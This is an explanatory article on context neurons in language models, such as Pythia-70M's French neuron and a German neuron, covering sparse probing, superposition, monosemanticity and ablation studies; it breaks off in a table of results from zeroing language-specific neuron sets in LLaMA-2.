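# Context neurons in language models, such as the French neuron

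## What context neurons are and how they were found

The French neuron is a unit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that activates on French text and hardly at all on text in other languages. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) described it along with similar units for other languages, for programming languages and for kinds of document such as US patents. They called all of these context neurons.

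In this field, a *feature* is a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as a word being a verb or a text being in French. A *context feature* is one that all or most of a passage shares, such as its language or its source. A *context neuron* fires on tokens within one such context and hardly at all elsewhere. By contrast, most neurons that researchers have examined in language models respond to a mix of unrelated things, and nobody can say in a few words what they detect. If some neurons can be described briefly, that is evidence about whether anyone could understand a model by studying its parts one at a time.

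### Neurons in a transformer

The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models and released them for study. They are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 512 entries in Pythia-70M. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which both read the residual stream and add their output to it. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, while the MLP uses only the current token's numbers.

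The neurons sit in the MLP's hidden layer. Each one computes

$$a = \sigma\big(w \cdot \gamma(h) + b\big)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the current token, $\gamma$ rescales it, and $w$ and $b$ are a list of weights and an offset that the model learned in training. The function $\sigma$ (in Pythia, a curve called GELU) turns strongly negative inputs into roughly zero and lets large positive inputs through almost unchanged. The result, $a$, is the neuron's activation on that token. The MLP then multiplies $a$ by a second learned list of numbers and adds the product to the residual stream, where later layers can use it.

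Gurnee and colleagues reserve the word *neuron* for the units just after $\sigma$, for a mathematical reason. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, and rotating every weight matrix that reads or writes it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so no single coordinate of the stream is especially likely to mean anything. The function $\sigma$ breaks this symmetry because it acts on each number separately. For example, a simplified $\sigma$ that replaces negatives with zero turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which $\sigma$ leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes matters. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that individual neurons have meanings of their own.

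### Sparse probing

Pythia-70M has 12,288 neurons and the largest model in the study has 524,288, too many to inspect by eye. Gurnee and colleagues searched them using sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal activations. A sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons, so with $k = 1$ it picks out a single neuron.

For French the procedure runs as follows. Take a large set of text sequences, each with a label for its language, and run them through the model. Average each neuron's activations over all the tokens of a sequence, so that the sequence becomes one number per neuron. Then score every neuron $j$ in a layer by the difference in class means:

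$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

Here $P$ is the set of French sequences, $N$ is the set of other sequences, and $a_{ij}$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ on sequence $i$. The method keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and fits a logistic regression on them, which turns a weighted sum of their average activations into a probability that the text is French. With one neuron, this amounts to choosing a cut-off. The method then tests the classifier on sequences not used to fit it, and repeats the process for each layer, feature and model.

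Three numbers grade the result. Precision is the share of the probe's "French" verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of the French sequences that it catches. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the test set has 1,000 French sequences and 8,000 others, and the probe correctly labels 950 of the French sequences but mislabels 30 of the others as French. Precision is 950/980, or 0.969, recall is 0.95, and F1 is 0.96. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a probe that labeled every sequence "not French" would be right 89% of the time, even though its recall and F1 would be zero.

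The ranking step is simple, so Gurnee and colleagues compared it with more elaborate methods, including an optimiser that can prove it has found the best $k$ neurons. Averaged over features and models, a single neuron chosen by difference in means reached an F1 of 0.832. The optimiser's choice reached 0.831 and took about 53 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the simple ranking. A neuron picked at random scored 0.573, which is a useful baseline for judging probes with middling scores.

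A probe's errors also help show what a neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as French nouns. Averaging activations over a sequence can hide this difference, because a neuron that fires strongly only on French nouns can have the same mean as one that fires weakly on every French token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the promising neurons' activations on every token. The claim that the French neuron responds to French in general, rather than to some part of it, depends on these per-token recordings.

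### What the search turned up

The study covered seven Pythia models. EleutherAI trained all of them on the same dataset, the Pile, in the same order, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size.

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
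| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

For natural languages, Gurnee and colleagues used 28,084 extracts from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The extracts were in Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Dutch. For code, they used 5,397 GitHub files in nine languages, including Python, Java, Go and HTML. For document type, they used 8,413 extracts from nine subsets of the Pile, including Wikipedia, medical abstracts, court opinions, the Enron emails and US patent documents.

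None of these datasets is perfectly clean. Europarl speeches resemble one another in style and topic, and Gurnee and colleagues worried that a probe might detect those similarities instead of the language. A shared style can't by itself separate French from Dutch, but a neuron that responds only to formal, parliamentary French would do as well on this test as one that responds to French in general. The code files contained licence text and comments. Gurnee and colleagues skipped the first 50 tokens of each file, but this helped little with HTML and XML, which contain ordinary prose throughout and had the lowest accuracy.

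Probing revealed highly specialised neurons for all three kinds of context. The paper shows three in detail: the French neuron, one for code in the programming language Go and one for US patent documents. It gives 21 more examples, covering natural languages in Pythia-70M, programming languages in Pythia-1B and Pile subsets in Pythia-6.9B. Each neuron activates almost only in its own context, with exceptions such as French names in English text.

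The Go neuron has the label 1B.L6.N3108, meaning neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia-1B. Layers are counted from zero, so this is the seventh of sixteen. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) describe a German neuron in Pythia-70M, L3N669. They fitted a one-neuron probe to 16,000 activations from German and English text and tested it on another 4,000. L3N669 reached an F1 of 0.97. This test is easier than distinguishing nine languages at once, because English was the only alternative. Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons in this small model that passed 0.85 at some point in training, most of them only briefly, so a good score on the German–English test is not rare.

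In the GitHub repository *sparse-probing*, Gurnee (wesg52) lists the neurons that the study found, but notes that they belong to an early release of Pythia, which has since changed. The same index in a current download may point to an unrelated neuron, so anyone looking these neurons up should check the model version. A smaller repository from the same account, *llm-context-neurons*, contains code for repeating the search, with the ten most predictive neurons for each language and each Pile subset.

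Gurnee and colleagues place context neurons mainly in the "middle layers", which must mean relative depth, since the models have anywhere from 6 to 32 layers. The middle is about two layers in Pythia-70M, where L3N669 is in the fourth of six, and could be a dozen or more in Pythia-6.9B. The paper comes closest to marking a boundary with a statistic on the neurons' weights that separates roughly the first quarter of the layers from the rest. That quarter is eight layers in Pythia-6.9B and four in Pythia-1B, where the Go neuron is slightly past it.

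### Telling one "return" from another

For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues compared a context neuron's average activation across contexts. The neuron 1B.L6.N3108 fires on "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only when the surrounding code is Go. This suggested to them that context neurons help to disambiguate tokens. For example, the token "Die" relates to death or dice in English but is a very common article in German. Adding a signal for German text to the signal for "Die" gives later layers the information needed to treat the token as an article.

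The idea is plausible, but the "return" result is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Any neuron that fires only on Go code will fire on "return" only in Go, whether or not the rest of the model uses it to tell one "return" from another. The activations show that the information is available. Experiments that switch the neuron off test whether the model depends on it, and they find that performance drops mainly in the neuron's own context.

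### How the evidence reaches the neuron

A neuron reads the residual stream at one token, and one token is often not enough to identify a language. "De", for example, is a common word in French, Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch. Only attention can bring in the rest of the evidence from earlier tokens. In Pythia, the attention block and the MLP of each layer run in parallel on the same input, so the layer 0 MLP receives information only about the current token. Its neurons therefore cannot distinguish French "de" from Spanish "de", and layer 1 is the earliest layer where a neuron could.

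Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context neurons add up many small pieces of evidence and apply a threshold. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that "de" adds 0.1 to the neuron's input, a distinctly French word such as "dans" adds 0.5, and the offset $b$ is −1. A stray "de" in an English sentence then leaves the activation close to zero. A few words of French push the sum past the threshold, and the neuron can keep firing even on a comma or a number, which gives no evidence of the language. Gurnee and colleagues offer this mechanism as a conceptual model and do not trace it through the French neuron's weights.

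Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, traced something similar in a different model, GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each attention head in the model's first layer assigns weights to the tokens so far and passes on a weighted average of information from them. Gibson found six of these heads that spread their weight widely over the preceding text, with weights that depend only slightly on which tokens are there. A head divides by a total to make its weights sum to one, and for these six the total is fairly stable. Treating that total as a constant makes the heads' combined output a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens, in which each token has a fixed effect on each first-layer neuron. Gibson could then calculate those effects from the model's parameters and a single sample text.

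For example, "favour", "whilst" and "BBC" raise the input to neuron 704, while "color", "gotten" and "Texas" lower it, so the neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. Gibson found hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding text in this way, and checked the calculation on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation between the calculated and true contributions of the six heads was 0.95. This approximation is less accurate on texts with an unusual share of very common words, such as the Bible, for which it was consistently too low.

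This is good evidence that attention can give a neuron a running total of clues from individual words, and that the total can be close to linear. The finding doesn't automatically apply to the French neuron. Pythia represents word order with rotary embeddings, which Gibson's decomposition does not cover, and most of Pythia's context neurons are in layers after the first. Gibson also selected neurons for their sensitivity to surrounding text, which is a looser requirement than firing in one context and almost nowhere else.

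### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of model size by training probes with $k$ from 256 down to 1 and comparing each model's best layer. On programming languages, probes limited to a few neurons did better in larger models. Some, but not all, context features had a dedicated neuron only in models that were large enough. Gurnee and colleagues explain this with an existing hypothesis that models learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves prediction, and that larger models learn more of them.

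A second process has the opposite effect. A model with neurons to spare can replace one coarse detector with several finer ones. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python code and for people shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for "all capitals" would then score worse on the larger model, even though that model draws more distinctions. A falling F1 score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the feature. Gurnee and colleagues proposed testing for splitting directly by trying to predict a coarse neuron's activation from the sum of a few finer ones, but left this to future work.

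## Whether a context neuron has one meaning, and how that fits with superposition

A neuron is *monosemantic* if it fires when one particular feature is present and at no other time. Gurnee and colleagues think their context neurons are monosemantic. This is a stronger claim than saying a probe can use them to recognize French, because a probe's score covers only the text in its test set, and a monosemantic neuron must also stay off in any other text that lacks its feature.

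A *polysemantic* neuron fires for several unrelated features, such as dice and poetry. A *faceted* neuron fires for several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. Gurnee and colleagues admit that "shared meaning" is subjective, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that the label can depend on what one accepts as a single concept. The label can also change with the definition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the two classes in a set of film reviews shared over 60% of these neurons. But a neuron that responded to film reviews in general would also count as polysemantic, and so would the French neuron if the classes were French speeches and French recipes.

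A layer is in *superposition* if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so that some of the features' directions must overlap. This forces neurons to be polysemantic. If 2,048 neurons respond to 100,000 features, the average neuron must respond to at least 48 of them. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A layer with as many features as neurons can store them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, so that each neuron responds to a mixture of features. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, random starting weights can also make neurons polysemantic in a network that has room for every feature. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons.

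Still, text contains many useful features. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, has learned about more people than that. If neurons are so scarce, it seems odd for one of Pythia-70M's 12,288 to be dedicated to French.

### Five features in two dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues give a small example of superposition that one can check by hand. Take five features, exactly one of which is present at any time, and write them as a list $x$ containing a single 1 and four 0s. The task is to squeeze $x$ into two numbers and then recover all five:

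$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(WW^{\top}x + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table with five rows and two columns, so $W^{\top}x$ is a pair of numbers, and multiplying by $W$ turns the pair back into five numbers. The constant $b$ shifts each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

If the five rows of $W$ are points spaced evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$, neighboring points are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present, each feature's reading before adding the shift $b$ is $\alpha^2$ times the cosine of the angle between its point and the present feature's point. The present feature should read 1 and its neighbors 0, so $\alpha^2 + b = 1$ and $0.309\,\alpha^2 + b = 0$, which gives $\alpha^2 = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$.

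| Feature being read | Angle from the one present | Before the shift | After the shift | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one present | 0° | 1.447 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Its two neighbors | 72° | 0.447 | 0.000 | 0 |
| The other two | 144° | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The recovery is perfect only because the features never occur together. If two features 144 degrees apart are both present, each gets the value 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output misses both. The absent feature between them gets 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447, so the output wrongly shows it as present.

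This example stores features in a small space, as the residual stream does, but still uses five separate ReLUs to read them out. Superposition among neurons means computing more features than there are neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues say researchers understand this less well.

### Compound words in the early layers

To look for superposition among real neurons, Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compound words whose parts mean something different together, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They compared text containing each compound with text containing only one of its two words. Many single neurons in the early layers distinguished these two kinds of text almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases.

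Gurnee and colleagues then added up the activations of three such neurons from one layer. Each neuron fires on "social security" and on other phrases, some of which activate it more strongly. But those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so "social security" is the phrase that activates all three together, and the sum separated it almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

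They believed this was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. By their own definitions it falls short of proof, because features stored along directions that don't line up with single neurons could also be spread over several polysemantic neurons. If such directions fully explained the result and were unrelated to the neurons, random mixtures of neurons should predict the compound words about as well as single neurons do, but single neurons did better. Nobody had counted the features, so the claim that they outnumber the neurons rests on arguments about how many names and phrases a model must recognize.

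The neurons' weights provide separate evidence. In the construction above, packing more features into two dimensions takes larger weights and a more negative constant. With ten features, $\alpha^2$ rises to 5.24 and $b$ falls to −4.24. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its offset, for every neuron in all seven models. Large weights with strongly negative offsets appeared mostly in the first quarter of the layers. They acknowledge that something other than superposition might explain this pattern, and that features which are not mutually exclusive might be in superposition without producing it. Its absence from the middle layers, where most context neurons are, therefore doesn't show that those layers are free of superposition.

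### Why French might get its own neuron

One reason is importance, meaning how much a feature helps the model's predictions. A signal for French is useful on every token of a French passage, while a signal for "social security" matters at one point in a sentence.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five artificial features of differing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the top four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives a general condition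 for sharing in a similar toy setting: features share space only when giving any one of them slightly more space would reduce the loss by the same amount. If extra space for one feature would always reduce the loss more than extra space for the others, that feature gets its own dimension.

Importance can't be the whole explanation, because in the pentagon even the most important feature shares dimensions with others. How often features occur together also matters. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two ways features A and B can interfere. In *alternating interference*, only one is present, and the model has to determine which. In *simultaneous interference*, both are present, and the model has to distinguish the combination from an unusually strong A.

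Suppose feature A adds 1 to the reading for A, and feature B, whose direction overlaps with A's, adds 0.4. If only one is present, the reading is 1 or 0.4, and a cut-off between those values correctly shows whether it is A. If both are present, the reading is 1.4. The output should then be the same as for A alone, but GELU keeps rising with its input, so the output is larger, as if A were more strongly present.

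If two independent features each occur with probability $p$, exactly one is present with probability $2p(1-p)$ and both are present with probability $p^2$. These probabilities are 0.0198 and 0.0001 at $p = 0.01$, and 0.18 and 0.01 at $p = 0.1$. Making the features ten times as common therefore makes the easy case, where only one is present, about nine times as common, and the hard case, where both are present, a hundred times as common. The benefit of representing a feature grows only tenfold. Rare features can therefore share a neuron with little interference. Compound words interfere even less, because a token can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors", so the two are never present together. But French text can also be legal, technical or full of numbers, so if a neuron combined French with one of those features, both would often be present at once.

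Evidence for French also builds up from many small clues, so intermediate values carry information. By contrast, detecting "social security" requires only the current token and the one before it, which leaves a wide gap between a match and a near miss. If interference from another feature added 0.4 to the reading for French, later layers could not distinguish it from the signal of a weakly French passage.

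This explanation doesn't account for the fact that context features often exclude one another, since few passages are both French and Go code. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together were the most likely to share dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe an imaginary model in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, and later layers use the context to distinguish the two. If interference were the only consideration, French and Go should be good candidates for sharing a neuron. The case for separate neurons therefore has to rest on importance and graded evidence, neither of which Gurnee and colleagues measured for French.

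Superposition remains a hypothesis supported by toy models, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. But the hypothesis led Gurnee and colleagues to expect dedicated neurons for context features, and they found some.

### Exceptions to the rule

Many of the code neurons do not fire inside code comments. This is reasonable for a code detector, since comments are mostly English, but it means that "this file is in Go" is not quite the right description. By contrast, the French neuron fires outside French text, on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France. Either the feature is broader than the language, or a French name is strong enough evidence to activate the neuron on its own. Both explanations are compatible with the neuron having a single meaning, though neither matches the label "French text" exactly.

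Labels can be further off than that. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for the names of different kinds of athlete, they found neurons that responded to a whole sport, including its vocabulary. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which appeared to be a neuron for Canada. Such a neuron could activate on every hockey player in a test set, so the probe's results would not reveal the mistake. The similar doubt about whether the French neuron responds only to formal, parliamentary French would be easier to settle by testing it on novels, recipes and text messages than on more speeches.

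### Rare second meanings

Reading the passages that activate a neuron most is a common way to interpret it, but can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 70M.L1.N111, in the second layer of Pythia-70M, fired on many unrelated phrases in 300 million tokens of text, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 passages might conclude that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

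A neuron can also score well as a detector of one feature while firing mostly on other things. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that predicted whether a token belonged to the title of a research paper with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. For example, suppose that one token in a thousand belongs to a title, and that a neuron fires on 95% of title tokens and 0.2% of all others. Its F1 is 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but in a million tokens of ordinary text, it fires 950 times on titles and about 2,000 times on other things.

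In this case the other activations were section titles, so the neuron had a broader meaning than its label, not a second one. But the same arithmetic could hide an unrelated meaning. French made up about a ninth of the language test set, which contained only text resembling French or the other eight languages. Recording the activation on every token of a larger corpus helps, but a random sample can still miss a sufficiently rare feature. Gurnee and colleagues recommend reading the strongest activations in kinds of text where one would expect little French. Tigges and colleagues report one such case in a much newer model, where a neuron for Colorado also responds, rarely, to tornadoes.

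Gurnee and colleagues say they did not prove that their context neurons are monosemantic. To prove it for the French neuron, they would have to define French exactly, which is hard for loanwords, names and mixed sentences, and then search billions of tokens for exceptions. They knew of no work that had rigorously shown any neuron in a transformer language model to be monosemantic.

### Comparison with untrained networks

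A probe may also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Regions of its brain seemed to respond because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends also running every interpretability method on networks with random weights. With 100 random networks, the p-value is (1 + n)/101, where n is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one.

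In one test, probes on the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. Another test used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The token embeddings, which are the input to the model's first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that. So training had helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

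Language identification seems especially prone to this problem. French and English text contain different tokens, so even a random neuron will have a somewhat different average activation on each. Averaging over hundreds of tokens makes small differences reliable, and the search picks the best of thousands of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared their probes with random neurons and random directions in the trained model, but did not measure how well an untrained model would do. The other evidence would be harder to reproduce in a random network. Its neurons are less likely to be nearly inactive on individual non-French tokens, and switching one off could not reduce the network's skill in French, because it has none.

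### Sharing with rare features

Even if the French neuron is as specialized as it looks, that isn't evidence against superposition elsewhere in the model. In some of the toy networks, the most important features had their own dimensions while less important ones shared dimensions in the same layer. Pythia could likewise have a neuron dedicated to French and represent thousands of compound words across the others.

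The French neuron may also respond to rare features unrelated to French. Gurnee and colleagues point out that even an important feature probably has rare features that almost never occur alongside it, and that the model may represent them together. The neuron would then rarely represent both meanings at once. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a result consistent with this: neurons in a larger model each contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. If the French neuron also fired on a string in computer logs that appears once in 100 million tokens, the model's predictions would barely suffer, and a sample of 300 million tokens would contain about three examples.

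## What happens when a context neuron is switched off

A probe can show that a neuron's activation rises on French text, but not that the model uses the activation. Researchers test this with *ablation*. They fix the neuron's activation at a constant value, whatever the text, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

### Choosing the constant

A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is its learned list of output weights. Fixing the activation at a constant $c$ therefore changes the stream at each token by

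$$(c - a)\,v$$

Zero ablation sets $c = 0$, which removes the neuron's contribution. Mean ablation sets $c$ to the neuron's average activation on some reference text.

Zero is the simpler choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no general reason to expect it to be neutral. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), zeroing typically puts a network in a state unlike those that occur in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the missing information. But in the image classifiers studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing did significantly less damage than using the mean.

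Setting a context neuron in Pythia to zero is easier to justify than usual, because its activation is normally close to zero outside its context.

With mean ablation, the result depends on the reference text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the method removes only the information that varies across that text. Suppose that a French neuron averages 2 on French and 0 on everything else. Fixing it at its French mean would leave the signal for French in place. Fixing it at its mean over nine equally common languages, 0.22, would add a faint French signal to every English sentence. The useful choice is its mean on another language, because later layers then receive the value they would normally receive in that language.

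### One neuron in a small model and in a large one

Gurnee and colleagues used zero ablation, fixing one context neuron at zero on every token of every sequence. In Pythia-70M, this raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating one context neuron raised the loss in its context by only 0.2%. Other contexts were nearly unaffected.

Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the loss on French starts at 3.0 in the small model and 2.0 in the large one. The small model's 8% rise would add 0.24 to its loss and lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 21%, since $e^{-0.24}$ is 0.79. The large model's 0.2% rise would add 0.004 and lower that probability by only 0.4%.

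Switching off the neuron does little damage outside French. There, $a$ is already close to zero, so the change from the ablation, $(0 - a)\,v$, is close to zero too. We could predict this from the activations alone, so the ablation only adds new information about how much worse the model does on French.

The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons (524,288 against 12,288). Two models are too few to show that a context neuron's importance falls in proportion to the number of neurons. The reported figures are also rounded, and the unrounded ones could give a ratio anywhere from 30 to 57. The two models also differ in depth, width and overall loss. Their context neurons probably detect different things too, because the paper's examples from Pythia-6.9B are for kinds of document, such as patents, and not for languages.

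In another pair of models, the effect of ablation shrank much more steeply with model size. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons associated with the agent of a sentence, the one performing the action. Performance at identifying agents fell by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and by 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million. The effect was about twelve times smaller in a model with less than three times as many parameters. This result and the previous one use different measures, so they can't be plotted on the same curve, but both suggest that ablation results from a small model are a poor guide to a larger one.

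### Redundancy

Some neurons that do well on probes have little measurable effect when switched off. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. They ablated these one at a time while the model answered questions about the same facts, and its answers barely got worse. They suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier, with the neuron only responding to the result, or that several neurons may do the same job, so removing one changes little.

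Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of compensation directly in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found six neurons in six different layers that raise the probability of words starting with a vowel after "an". They first removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, so that nothing else there could compensate, and then removed every possible combination of the six. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

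| Removed from the group of six | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

L14:11888 is the strongest of the six. Keeping only this neuron lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, yet removing only this neuron barely changes it. Someone who removed the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Not every group is this redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron, L23:6134, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

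A weak ablation result is therefore ambiguous. The 0.2% effect in Pythia-6.9B may be small partly because other neurons carry the same signal. Probing may not reveal those neurons, since Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the fewest predictive neurons can miss others that are redundant with the ones it picks.

### What the German neuron does

The most detailed study of a single context neuron is of L3N669, the German neuron in Pythia-70M. When Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its mean value on English text, the loss on German text rose by over 10%. This is close to the 8% increase for French, although the two experiments used different languages and ablation values.

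The neuron could affect predictions directly or indirectly. Its *direct effect* comes from its output passing straight through the residual stream to the model's final step, which turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its *indirect effect* comes through attention and MLP neurons in the two later layers, whose outputs depend on the neuron's output.

Quirke and colleagues separated the direct and indirect effects by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally on a passage and saved the activations of everything after the neuron. They then ran it again with the neuron fixed at its English mean and copied the saved activations back in. Because this kept the later layers' activations unchanged, any rise in loss had to come through the direct route. To measure the indirect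 effect, they saved the later activations from a run with the neuron ablated and copied them into a run with the neuron intact.

Both effects were large. To examine the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues multiplied the neuron's output weights by the weights that produce each token's final score. They did this for 188 common German tokens and 188 common English ones, excluding tokens common in both languages. The neuron strongly raises the scores of the German tokens, which makes them more likely whatever words precede them, and leaves the English scores almost unchanged.

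The indirect effect depends on the preceding words. Some later neurons respond to the beginning of a token sequence that is common in German and raise the score of the token that completes it, but only if L3N669 is active. As a simplified example, suppose the right preceding tokens add 1 to such a neuron's input, the German signal adds another 1, and the offset is −1. The input is positive only when both are present. Quirke and colleagues call this combination a contextual n-gram circuit (an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens).

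Quirke and colleagues studied the circuit on 189 three-token sequences, and ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on these. This increase isn't representative of German in general, because they cherry-picked the sequences, as they openly acknowledge. They chose sequences where ablation raised the loss a lot, with more of the rise indirect than direct, and where the loss was low with the neuron intact, which makes any rise larger in percentage terms. The sequences show that the circuit exists, but the 10% figure for ordinary German text is the better measure of how much the neuron matters.

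### Detection came before use

EleutherAI saved copies of Pythia, called checkpoints, at many points in training, so Quirke and colleagues could follow the neuron's history. Around checkpoint 10, the model quickly gained most of its ability in both English and German. It learned to predict nearly all of the 189 sequences at this stage, and most of the 229 neurons that detected German well at some point in training started doing so then. By checkpoint 15, many of these neurons no longer detected German well.

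Most of the 229 neurons that distinguished the two languages well had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language when ablated. This is strong evidence against treating a good probe score as a sign that a neuron matters for prediction. Quirke and colleagues don't know why the model learned so many of these neurons.

L3N669 became a good German detector before the rest of the model came to depend on it. Its F1 reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German by only 0.4%. Its F1 peaked at 0.97 around checkpoint 30, while the effect of ablation kept growing, to over 10% at checkpoint 100.

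It is unclear what the model gained from this. At checkpoint 10 it could already predict the 189 sequences without L3N669, and its loss on them improved only marginally afterwards. It replaced that method with one that fails when this single neuron is switched off.

Quirke and colleagues guess that the circuit reduces interference, because requiring the German signal as well would stop unrelated text from partly activating the neurons that detect these sequences. If so, the benefit would appear mainly in text without these sequences, and the loss on the sequences themselves could not reveal it. The guess is reasonable, but they did not test it.

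### Sets of language neurons in larger models

Research on larger models has mostly switched off whole sets of neurons. Much of it builds on a method from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They count a neuron as active on a token if its activation is above zero, and record how often it is active in each language. Dividing these frequencies by their sum gives shares $p_k$ that add up to one, and the neuron's score is their entropy:

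$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A low score means the neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. With seven languages, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the others scores 0.47, while one equally active in all seven scores 1.95. Tang and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring 1% and required each neuron to be active often in at least one language. These criteria are looser than the definition of a context neuron, which must fire very rarely outside its context.

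In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons, including 6,082 for French and 836 for English. Most were in the first and last few layers, unlike the mid-depth context neurons in Pythia. Tang and colleagues zeroed each language's neurons, had the model answer open-ended questions, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons zeroed | Grade for French answers | Grade for Spanish answers |
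|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random neurons | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese set | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French set | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish set | 2.57 | 2.01 |

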